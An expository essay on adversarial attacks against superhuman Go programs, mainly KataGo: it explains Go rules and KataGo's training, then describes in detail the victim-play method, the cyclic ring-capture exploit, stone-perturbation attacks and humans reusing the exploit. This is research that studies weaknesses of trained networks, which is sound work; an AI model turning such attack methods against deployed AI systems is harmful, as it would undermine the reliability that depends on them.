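# What losing positions in Go reveal about what search-trained networks know

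## What is a Go network trained to do, and what would it mean for it to know the aim of the game?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programs have outplayed the best humans since March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. KataGo, a free program of the same family that David Wu (2019) described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also plays far above the human level. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

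These defeats leave it unclear what the program's neural network has learned. It may have learned the aim of the game but misjudge certain positions, or it may have learned only a large number of judgements that fit familiar kinds of positions. Telling these possibilities apart requires some knowledge of the rules and more of how the network learns.

### The rules

A full-size board has 19 lines each way, and stones go on the 361 points where the lines cross. Black moves first. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured. KataGo (2021) sets out the rules in the exact form that the program applies, and nearly all of them depend on which points are next to each other along the lines, not diagonally. Stones of one colour that are connected this way, directly or through other stones of the same colour, form a group. An empty point next to a group is a liberty of that group. A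 single stone has four liberties in the open, three at the edge and two in the corner, and a pair of stones side by side in the open has six.

A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. If a white stone in open space has black stones on three of its four sides, Black can capture it by playing on the fourth. If White plays there first, the two white stones form a group with three liberties instead of one. The University of Alberta's notes for programmers list the steps of a move in order: place the stone, remove any enemy group with no liberties, and then check the new stone's own group. If that group has no liberties, the move was suicide, which most programs forbid.

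Eyes matter because of this order. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. In the corner below, six black stones (B) enclose two eyes, at a1 and c1, and White (W) has filled every outside liberty.

```
3   W  W  W  W  .
2   B  B  B  B  W
1   .  B  .  B  W
    a  b  c  d  e
```

White cannot play at a1. The new stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the black group still has a liberty at c1. White cannot play at c1 either, because the group still has a liberty at a1. White would have to fill both points in a single turn to capture the group, so a group with two separate eyes is safe as long as its owner does not fill one of them.

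Without the black stone at b1, the points a1, b1 and c1 form one eye, and the outcome depends on whose turn it is. Black can restore the two eyes by playing at b1. If White plays there first, Black can never make two eyes and cannot save the group, provided the surrounding white stones are safe. Go players describe a group's status as alive if the opponent cannot capture it, dead if its owner cannot save it, and unsettled if the outcome depends on who moves next.

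Sometimes two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes. The players are then in a capturing race, in which each tries to remove the other's liberties first. If both groups have three liberties and none in common, the player who moves first wins. If Black has three and White has four, White wins even when Black starts. Real races are seldom this simple. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists some complications: shared liberties, eyes of different sizes that are worth different numbers of liberties, and fights in which three or four groups depend on each other.

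The rules cover liberties, capture and the final count, but not life and death, with one narrow exception for groups that a simple algorithm can prove safe. A player who calls a group dead is predicting what good play would lead to, and has to work this out by reading ahead or recognise it from experience.

The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, as the University of Alberta teaches it, a player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths over empty points reach only their colour. Suppose that on a five-by-five board, Black has filled the third column and White the fourth. Black has 5 stones and 10 empty points, White has 5 stones and 5 empty points, and Black leads by 15 to 10. (In a real game White also receives fixed compensation for moving second, typically 7.5 points.) Now suppose the players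 stop with a lone white stone among Black's ten points. The other nine points connect to both colours, so neither player scores them. White leads by 11 to 5, although Black could have captured the stone if play had continued.

Human players avoid this result by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them before counting. A program that plays millions of games against itself needs a more mechanical method, and area scoring allows one. A player who fills in a point of their own area exchanges an empty point for a stone and loses nothing, so both sides can keep playing until they have captured every dead stone. Territory scoring, the Japanese method, counts surrounded points and prisoners (British Go Association, *Comparison of Some Go Rules*), and under it the extra moves can lose a player points. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, called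 this property of area scoring the critical factor for training because it makes the end of the game easy to automate. When he later drafted rules for KataGo, he asked that alternating moves alone settle the status of every group, without any separate hypothetical play (lightvector, *KataGo planned rules*).

### How the network learns

Game programs have long had two parts, a search that looks ahead and an evaluation that scores positions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In KataGo, the evaluation is done by a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a board position and produces several outputs. The two most important come from the policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head, which gives the probability that the player to move will win.

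KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations from the current position, one position at a time. Each pass follows moves down the existing tree, favouring those that the policy head rates as probable and those that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into every position along the path. The number of passes per move, called visits, is the usual measure of how much the program searches. Moves that keep looking good collect most of the visits, and KataGo chooses its move based on these counts.

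KataGo produces its training data by playing itself. In the main run that Wu reported, a quarter of the turns got a full search, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 after two days, and the others got a quick search of 100 visits, later 200. Only the turns with a full search went into the training data. For each, the program stored the position and each move's share of the visits, after subtracting some visits that it had forced only for exploration. It never resigned. When a game ended, the program scored the board and labeled each stored position from that game with the result. Training then adjusted the network's weights to fit these records, and a new network took over the self-play once it had won at least 100 of 200 test games against the old one.

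Search makes the network play better than it would alone, the network learns from the better play, and the next search starts from an improved network. Wu's run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. Volunteers have kept a successor run going since November 2020, and by KataGo's own statistics it has passed 106 million training games. That run switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 used older convolutional networks, which process the board mainly through small neighbourhoods of points.

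What training minimises is a loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the records. KataGo's has the three parts that it inherited from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's more general successor:

$$L = 1.5\,\log\frac{1}{q}\;+\;\sum_{m} s_m \log\frac{1}{p_m}\;+\;0.00003\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part, $-1.5 \ln q$, applies to the value head. Here $q$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome, win or loss, and 1.5 is a fixed weight. If the network gave the player to move a 90% chance of winning and that player won, the term is about 0.16. If the player lost, it is about 3.45. Confident errors therefore make the term large, and over many similar positions the network minimizes its average by predicting how often such positions actually led to a win.

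The second part concerns the policy head. The sum runs over all moves $m$, where $s_m$ is the share of visits that the search gave to move $m$ and $p_m$ is the network's probability for that move. If the search gave 70% of its visits to one move and 30% to another, the term is smallest when the network outputs exactly 70% and 30%, even if the search was wrong.

In the last part, $\theta$ stands for the weights. It penalises large ones, with a constant of 0.00003, and carries no information about Go.

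KataGo adds further outputs, each with its own term in the loss. One predicts who will own each point of the board at the end, and another predicts the final score. Wu argues that these help because the result of a game alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the ownership term does. Without these targets, a shorter test run needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The ownership output is also the closest thing in the network to an explicit judgement of whether a group is alive or dead, since a group that the network treats as dead should show up as the opponent's area. The score prediction also affects the choice of moves, although Wang and colleagues describe the extra outputs as only aids to training. By Wu's account, the search maximises a sum in which a win counts +1 and a loss −1, plus a bonus or penalty for the margin that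 stayed below 0.4 for most of the main run, so winning takes priority over a larger margin.

### What comes from the search and what comes from the game

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower, stronger process. In the strict sense, only KataGo's policy head is distilled from search. It learns to produce immediately the distribution over moves that the search reached after hundreds of visits. Eric Jang, who comes from robotics, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had long found it mysterious how a ten-layer network can stand in for simulating something so deep in the game tree.

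The value head, unlike the policy head, is trained to predict the result of the game, as the engine counted it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same division for AlphaZero programs in general. The difference affects how errors survive. If the search mistakes a doomed group for a safe one, the policy target records the moves that follow from this misjudgement. The value target does not record the misjudgement itself, because the game continues and the final count will reflect the loss if the opponent captures the group.

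But a player has to actually capture the group. The same program plays both sides in these games, and if neither side tries the capture, the group stands at the end and counts as area. The label correctly records who won, but how well it indicates who would have won under correct play depends on the quality of the play that followed.

The division also has exceptions in KataGo. In 2.5% of positions, Wu's program branches off to try an unusual move, and since nobody finishes these side games, the search's own estimate serves as the value target there. A larger departure dates from January 2020. According to KataGo's notes on its methods, the network has since had additional value outputs that predict what the search will estimate over the following turns. For turn $t$ the target is

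$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t' \ge t} \lambda^{\,t'-t}\, V(t')$$

where $V(t')$ is the search's estimate at turn $t'$, and $\lambda$ sets how far ahead the average reaches. Three versions look roughly 6, 16 and 50 turns into the future. These outputs are distilled from search. The main value head, the one that predicts the winner, corresponds to $\lambda$ approaching 1 and still learns from the final result.

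The heads are short final stages on top of one shared body, so a feature learned from one target is available to all of them. A network can learn a good deal from move prediction alone. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu recalls a small network he had trained only to predict the next move of human players. It had formed an internal feature that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory, though its training targets included neither outcome nor score.

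The network also gets less data about who wins than about which moves to play. Each fully searched position provides a distribution over moves, while a game of a few hundred moves provides one result, win or loss, that all its positions share. Wu told Go Magic that in a plain AlphaZero setup, the part that predicts the winner therefore learns more slowly and with more noise. He addresses this with the quick searches on three quarters of the turns, which produce more finished games in the same computing time.

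### Where the rules enter

Hand-written code applies the rules of Go. It limits the search to legal moves and removes captured stones after each move in the tree, so the search examines only positions that the rules would produce. When a line of play reaches the end of a game, the search uses the counted result instead of the network's estimate, as Wang and colleagues explain. This seldom happens in the middle of a game on the full board, because the end is a hundred or more moves away, so the values at the tips of the tree usually come from the value head. The engine also counts every finished self-play game, and that count supplies the value head's training target.

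The network receives some consequences of the rules directly as inputs. Besides the stones and the recent moves, Wu's code marks which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties. It marks moves that the ban on repeating a position makes illegal, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long chase in which each move threatens capture. It also marks areas that would stay safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. An algorithm by David Benson proves this kind of safety, and the self-play rules let a player leave dead stones inside such areas without capturing them, which is the exception mentioned earlier. Most living groups do not meet this strict standard during a game. Further inputs state which variant of the rules applies and how many points White receives in compensation. The inputs about liberties, ladders and safe areas help but are not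 essential. A test run without them, and without two small shortcuts for the end of the game, needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

The network must learn everything else, including that a group without liberties is removed from the board, that two eyes make a group safe, and that the larger area wins. If its outputs are consistent with these facts, that is because such outputs lowered the loss on the positions that self-play happened to produce. When the network plays without search, the engine only supplies the inputs just listed and filters out illegal moves.

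### Two readings of the same network

The KataGo program as a whole has the aim of the game built in. Its search maximises a quantity that its author defined in terms of winning, and its engine can determine who has won. The dispute is about the network, which has no such code and learned only from examples. If the network knows the aim, something in its computation plays the role of the winning condition, so that its judgement of a position depends on what the facts on the board, such as the status of groups, imply for the final count. But the network could also produce the same pair of outputs without this, by using a large number of learned associations between arrangements of stones and results.

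On the objective reading, the network aims to win under the rules but is wrong about some facts, such as whether a group is alive. If so, its errors should look like they follow from a mistaken premise. Its moves and its estimated chance of winning should make sense together for a player who thinks the doomed group is alive, and correcting that premise should carry over to every position where it matters. Its evaluation should also change if the rules change so that a win becomes a loss.

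According to the pattern reading, the network has learned only judgements that fit common positions, and nothing connects those judgements to the aim of the game. If so, its errors should appear in positions that are rare in the training data, even when those positions are simple under the rules. Further training on examples should correct errors in similar positions but not in other positions that involve the same fact. In strange enough positions, the network's outputs may contradict one another.

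## How were positions found that superhuman programs misplay?

Both readings predict good moves in ordinary positions, so only positions that KataGo misplays can tell them apart. Some must exist, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions and nobody can compute perfect play, but they are hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the weaknesses that came to light in 2022. Self-play removes the weaknesses it encounters, but when both sides share an error, they may never exploit it, so finding it takes an opponent that does not share it.

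### Training an opponent against one victim

Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent by a method they call victim-play. It follows KataGo's training process, except that the new network, the adversary, plays all its games against a victim whose weights never change. The training data includes only positions where the adversary is to move, so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than imitate it. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with the victim's 40, and takes about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

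The attackers could feed any position to the victim's network and read its outputs, but did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. In the game itself, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The main change is in the search. At its own turns in the tree, the adversary uses KataGo's usual rule and follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

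$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $x$ is the current position, $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability that the adversary's policy head gives to $c$. $S$ counts the positions examined so far below a point in the tree, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how much the search explores. At the opponent's turns, an ordinary search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, looking for the reply that is worst for the searching player. The adversarial search instead draws a reply at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head. Positions where the victim is to move do not count towards $S$ or $\bar V$ unless the game has ended there.

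Suppose a move wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends, and the victim's policy head gives a 95% probability of ignoring it. An ordinary search that finds the defence will value the move at close to zero, while the adversarial search will value it at about 0.95. The adversary therefore learns to set traps that a competent opponent would refute.

This basic version, called S for "sample", is a nearly exact model of a victim that plays without search. A second version, S++, also averages the policy over rotated and mirrored boards, as KataGo does, which can require eight times as much computation per prediction. The recursive version, R, runs the victim's own tree search at each of the victim's turns. It predicts a searching victim as accurately as possible, but the computation grows with the victim's visits. For an adversary that uses 600 visits, simulating only 100 visits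 of victim search adds about 60,000 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained with S, even against victims that search, and the adversary sometimes loses games as a result. It lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, and in five of those it had a winning position but let the victim escape. R found the right move in all five positions when the researchers replayed them. Ten simulated visits were enough in two cases, but one case needed 100,000.

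The adversary started from random weights because the attackers had ruled out copying the victim's weights and hoped that a random start would lead it to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a somewhat stronger Go player. A random network loses nearly every game against KataGo, but it can learn from these losses because every finished game provides a training target for its ownership output. The starting weights influence what the method finds. When the researchers started one adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint (a version of the network saved partway through training), it learned to set up corners where whoever moves first loses stones. This strategy beat a patched victim that was forbidden to pass, but the unpatched program did not have the weakness.

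### From weak victims to strong ones

The first adversary won by getting the victim to pass too early. In response, Wang and colleagues patched the victim so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result, and then repeated the attack. They explain on the project page *Cyclic attack* that they did this to force the adversary to learn something more interesting. The second run produced the cyclic adversary, which also beats the unpatched program.

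The researchers trained the adversary against a curriculum of 28 increasingly strong opponents, to give it a chance of winning early on. The first eleven were successive KataGo checkpoints playing without search, from a 6-block network early in KataGo's training to the 2022 KataGo network. The other seventeen used the 2022 network with search, increasing from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next opponent once its win rate passed 50%, or 75% from the 2-visit stage onwards.

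A strong Go player on the team sampled games from throughout this run to see how the strategy developed. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest checkpoint without any plan a human could recognise. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat the 2022 KataGo network playing without search. It got the victim to build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by stones that the victim could have captured immediately. Often the victim then filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and lost both. The huge group sometimes formed a ring, but more often did not. The cyclic attack became the main strategy at around 270 million steps. The adversary began to win regularly against victims with substantial search only near 500 million steps, once its traps were decided at least three moves before the capture.

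As the adversary switched to huge groups, it began to lose more often to the weakest checkpoint. The team's expert did not think this early network recognized the danger. It made many defensive captures even when far ahead, and some happened to save the group. A victim can therefore survive an attack without evaluating the position any more accurately.

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia V100 graphics processors, where one GPU-day is one processor running for a day. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the attack used at most about 14% as much computation. Its share of games was smaller, about 1 million against 57 million, because games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of computation to generate. After 1,206 GPU-days the adversary already won 94% of its games against the patched victim at 4,096 visits,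 and the remaining roughly 1,000 GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points. The earlier passing exploit took only 20 GPU-days.

### Exploiting a weakness or playing better

An opponent that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. The adversary was trained with less compute than KataGo, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out, since a more efficient method might produce a stronger player with less compute. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a cycle of results, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. This could not happen if strength at Go were a single scale.

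One of the researchers, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary in both games they played, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary's skill carries over poorly even to some other KataGo checkpoints. The results were unexpected because earlier research had argued that circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger.

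### How much a best opponent could win

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. The exploitability of a player $\pi$ is the amount by which the best possible opponent would outdo the result of perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma,\pi) - v^{*}$$

In this formula, $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of opponent $\sigma$ against $\pi$, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and $v^{*}$ is the average result if both sides play perfectly. If the players take Black equally often, $v^{*}$ is zero. The maximum is over every possible way the opponent could play. Researchers have computed this maximum exactly for a two-player form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, but Go is far too large for this calculation.

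Any particular adversary is one candidate for $\sigma$, so its result cannot exceed the maximum. An adversary that wins 97% of its games averages $0.97 - 0.03 = 0.94$, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. We learn almost nothing about exploitability from an adversary that wins no games, because a better one may exist.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, developed a very similar attack at about the same time. They point out that once the opponent's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best response to it. Their search also takes the opponent's replies from the opponent's policy head. They first tested the attack on games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, and against near-optimal players it recovered at least 95% of the true value in nearly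 every case. In Go, they attacked reproductions of AlphaZero.

Their results show how loose a lower bound can be, because improving the attack alone greatly raised its win rate against the same victim. When they trained the attack directly against AlphaZero at 800 visits, it won roughly 20% of its games. After they added a curriculum that raised the victim's search from 1 visit to 800, they reported a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the training curves as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

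Timbers and colleagues also compared two ways of training the value head. One program learned from the final results of games and the other from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second program was stronger, winning about three quarters of the games between them, but the attack without a curriculum beat it about 40% of the time, twice as often as it beat the first. This would be expected if final results correct some errors that a program's own estimates pass on. However, the comparison covers only one pair of programs, and the attack's success rates are lower bounds on how often each program could be beaten.

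These victims were less clearly superhuman. Nobody had matched them against humans or KataGo, and Wang and colleagues could estimate their strength only indirectly, as somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. KataGo is a firmer test because it is clearly stronger than any human, and because others can download it and repeat the attack.

### Adding stones to recorded games

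In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, each inside an area that one side already controlled. An examiner, KataGo with 800 visits, had to judge that playing the stone was worth no more than passing. The attack succeeded if the program under test handled the original position correctly and the altered one badly. Since the examiner might make the same mistake, the method made it consider the move that had been best in the original position.

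With two added stones and KataGo searching 50 visits, the attack found a position in 58% of the games where KataGo badly misjudged who was winning, and one in 68% where it chose a losing move. These percentages are not error rates, because a game counts if the attack finds even one bad position among its candidates, which averaged about 600,000 per game. In one example, KataGo gives up the capture of a large white group to rescue four of its own stones. Most of the errors are obvious. Three amateurs checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm every losing move the network made without search, but only 70% of those it made with search.

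Wang and colleagues object that these inputs are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones, and the added stones make it look as if the program had just wasted a turn, which it would not have done. They add that an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues also found that the networks rely heavily on the last move. In the example above, KataGo finds the capture even without search if the input gives a different white move as the most recent one. Averaging the network's policy over two orderings of the recent moves cut the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move from 84% to 58%, but two-stone attacks still worked in 89% of games.

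The errors matter even if unusual move histories caused them, because the best move in Go does not depend on the order in which the stones were played, except where the ban on repeating a position applies. A network that had learned this would ignore most of the history. But errors that an unusual history can cause are poor evidence of how the network evaluates groups of stones. Lan and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no way to steer a program into these positions during a game.

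### What a trained attack can reveal

Victim-play avoids the problem of false histories because the victim chooses all its own moves. It also leads to positions that almost never occur in self-play, where neither side spends a hundred moves luring the other into building a ring. The adversary earns its reward by finding positions that the network misjudges.

But this also makes the positions a biased sample. The adversary kept whatever beat one particular victim, so its games can't be used to estimate how often KataGo errs against normal opponents. They contain only errors large enough to lose the game, and the cyclic attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked an easier exploit. Some of what the adversary learns may also be specific to one set of weights. At one point in its training, the adversary that exploited passing won over 90% of its games against both the 2022 KataGo network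 and an earlier checkpoint. As it continued training against the 2022 network, its win rate against the earlier checkpoint fell to about 22%.

The cyclic adversary also won games against two superhuman programs it was not trained against, 8 of 132 against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary plays at novice strength, so it could hardly have won those games unless the two programs shared some of KataGo's weakness.

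## What happens in a cyclic attack, and what does the network get wrong?

In a cyclic attack, the attacker tries to reach a position like the one below, though in real games the ring is larger and less regular. Sixteen black stones form a ring around eight white ones, and more white stones, which we assume are safe, surround the ring from outside.

```
7  .  W  W  W  W  W  .
6  W  B  B  B  B  B  W
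5  W  B  W  W  W  B  W
4  W  B  W  W  W  B  W
3  W  B  W  W  .  B  W
2  W  B  B  B  B  B  W
1  .  W  W  W  W  W  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

Only one empty point, e3, touches the ring, and it is also the only liberty of the white stones inside. If Black plays there first, he captures those eight stones, and the ring can live in the space they leave. If White plays there first, the ring has no liberties left, so White captures all sixteen of its stones and rescues the eight inside. (White's inner group also has no liberties at that moment, but the opponent's stones are removed first.) Whoever moves first gets all 25 points within the outer white stones, a 50-point difference in the score.

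The white stones inside the ring are dead only while the ring is alive. Players normally leave such stones on the board, since capturing them gains nothing while the ring is safe. The attack works if the victim keeps treating the inner stones as dead after White's outer stones have turned the position into a capturing race.

### One game in stages

Kellin Pelrine, the strong player on the attackers' team, annotated a game that Wang and colleagues present as typical. The victim, the 2022 KataGo network with the patch against early passing, played Black and searched 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, a slightly earlier version than the final one, played White and searched 600 visits per move.

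White, the attacker, opened badly. By move 9 the victim's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a human in a high-level match would have had a large advantage from that position.

At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere White played low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and left the rest of the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped the attack later. A player who is strong in an area can usually ignore an enemy move there safely, and Black went on to ignore several.

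White started to use the dead stones at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounded Black's stones in the top left, which had formed an isolated ring. At move 189, Black could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with any of several straightforward moves. Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the group. White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves, according to the record on the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

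The ring at move 189 still lacked one stone. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network probably treats a nearly complete ring like a complete one. The adversary trained on boards of 7 by 7 and larger, but it only built rings, and only won, on boards of at least 12 by 12.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost, and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let the victim save it. One cause was the adversary's search, which assumed that the victim would not defend. Another may be that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings itself. In the other six games the victim broke out by capturing some surrounding stones or by connecting to another of its groups. These escapes are weak evidence that the victim had evaluated the danger correctly, because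 most of the moves were also ones that a player with a large lead would make just to finish the game safely.

When the attack fails, the adversary loses nearly the whole board. *Adversarial policies in Go* presents ten sample games against a victim with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

Strange play alone does not produce these collapses. Wang and colleagues also programmed some very simple opponents, which played random moves, moved around the edge of the board or mirrored the victim's last move. Their games look nothing like normal Go either, yet they almost never beat the patched victim, even when it played without search. However, opponents this weak might fail to punish the victim's errors.

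### How confident the victim is, and when it is wrong

In a typical lost game, the victim's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game. Then it collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Some of that confidence is justified. Until its last chance to save the ring, the victim would win if both sides played well. A strong human who saw the danger would also be confident, because one defensive move would be enough. During this period, the high estimate is correct about the position and wrong only about how the victim will play.

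The victim's moves show the misjudgement sooner. At move 189 of the annotated game the ring was unsettled, and a player who knew this would have defended it. After that the ring was dead, and the estimate was wrong too because the victim still expected to win. The time between the last chance to save the ring and its capture is usually short, averaging 6.4 moves in 25 games against a victim with 1,600 visits. But it can be much longer. In one of Pelrine's later games against a KataGo program, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, although it still had a number of liberties, and the program resigned only when Pelrine captured it at move 237.

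The researchers also measured the victim's prediction loss, the value term of the training loss without its fixed weight, which is largest for confident errors. In games the adversary won, the average loss was higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is compatible with the victim's evaluation changing one move before the capture, because play usually continues long after the capture.

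In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. Wang and colleagues picked one game at random and found such swings during a ko fight. A ko is a shape in which the players could go on recapturing a single stone from each other forever. The ban on repeating a position stops a player from taking back at once, so they first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The victim, which had White and 4,096 visits, gave these estimates according to *Adversarial policies in Go*:

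| Move | Victim's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the ring at move 273, and the game ended at move 347.

A ko fight can reverse the fate of a group, so some movement in the victim's estimates is normal. But if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the chance that an estimate of $p$ later rises to $q$ is at most $p/q$. An estimate below 1% should therefore reach 99% at most about one time in a hundred, and the same limit applies to a fall from 99% to 1%. Before nearly every reversal in the table, the victim's estimate was close to 0% or 100%. If its estimates were accurate, five reversals like these would occur less than once in a hundred million games.

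The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly and are less confident. This is expected, because its value head learned from the results of games against this victim and so had to predict whether the victim would fall into the trap. Its better forecasts partly reflect knowledge of the opponent, and do not show that it can read the status of a ring.

A network of this general type can learn to predict such games, as figures from the earlier passing exploit show. In 250 games against the passing adversary, the victim played without search and won three. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 134 points. The adversary estimated its own chance at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%.

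Apart from the swings, the victim's moves and estimates are consistent with each other. A player who was sure that the ring was alive would not spend a move defending it and would expect to win. We would expect this consistency under the objective reading, but also to some extent under the pattern reading, because both heads share one body and learned from the same games. The swings seem harder to reconcile with a single mistaken premise. However, that victim was also searching, and its estimate may have changed depending on whether the search found the capture, so the swings are not direct evidence of what the network computes.

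### Why other programs rarely lost although they share the error

The adversary's few wins against Leela Zero (6.1% of games) and ELF OpenGo (3.5%) also came from the cyclic attack, according to Tony Wang, the paper's first author. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF used 80,000. At these settings, each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network playing at 128 visits, a level Wang and colleagues estimate is already superhuman.

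These low win rates may understate how much the other programs share KataGo's weakness. Wu tested this more directly by giving other networks positions with ring-shaped groups and reading their outputs. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he recalls trying this with ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years earlier. He also tried it with MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. In all three, both the policy and the value were badly wrong, as in KataGo. Wu therefore knew of the misjudgement before the attack, and by his account only a program that plays for these positions was new.

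An experienced Go player explains the gap in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's summary of its results. The programs misjudge the same final positions, but they differ in which move they prefer when many moves seem to win. The adversary spends most of the game in a lost position, and meanwhile a different victim may make a move that ruins the trap, without any sign that it has detected a threat. The adversary has little defence against this because it learned the habits of one network and leaves openings that this network never uses. Even from a winning position, it often blunders several times before it wins, and training never corrects these blunders because its usual victim does not punish them.

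This effect can be strong. In the annotated game, Black made 58 moves between the start of the encirclement and its last chance. Suppose another program misjudges rings exactly as KataGo does, but each of its 58 moves has a 5% chance of spoiling the trap by accident. The trap then survives in $0.95^{58}$, or about 5%, of games. The 5% chance per move is invented, but the calculation shows that win rates like those against Leela Zero and ELF could occur even if the programs judge the ring the same way.

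If this explanation is right, a more careful attacker should do much better against the same programs. According to the team's page *Human games*, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000 visits, more than it used against the adversary. Nine games are a small sample, but the difference between Pelrine's 67% win rate and the adversary's 6% is too large to be due to chance.

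### Humans using the attack

Pelrine, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues describe the method in three steps. The attacker sets up an inside group and lets the program surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally makes its capture certain before the program defends. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

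In one of these games, KataGo used 100,000 visits and a newer network that should be at least as strong as the 2022 one. Pelrine had the inside group in place by move 36. By move 95, closing the ring was Black's best move, so forming a ring is not in itself a mistake. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save any of its stones in that corner.

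On the online Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and then the strongest program available there. In the game that Pelrine lost, the attack still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then gave the program handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before the game began, and won at each handicap. A human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

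In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps. At move 141 the program could easily have made its group live or captured key white stones. It did neither, lost the group, and resigned at move 227.

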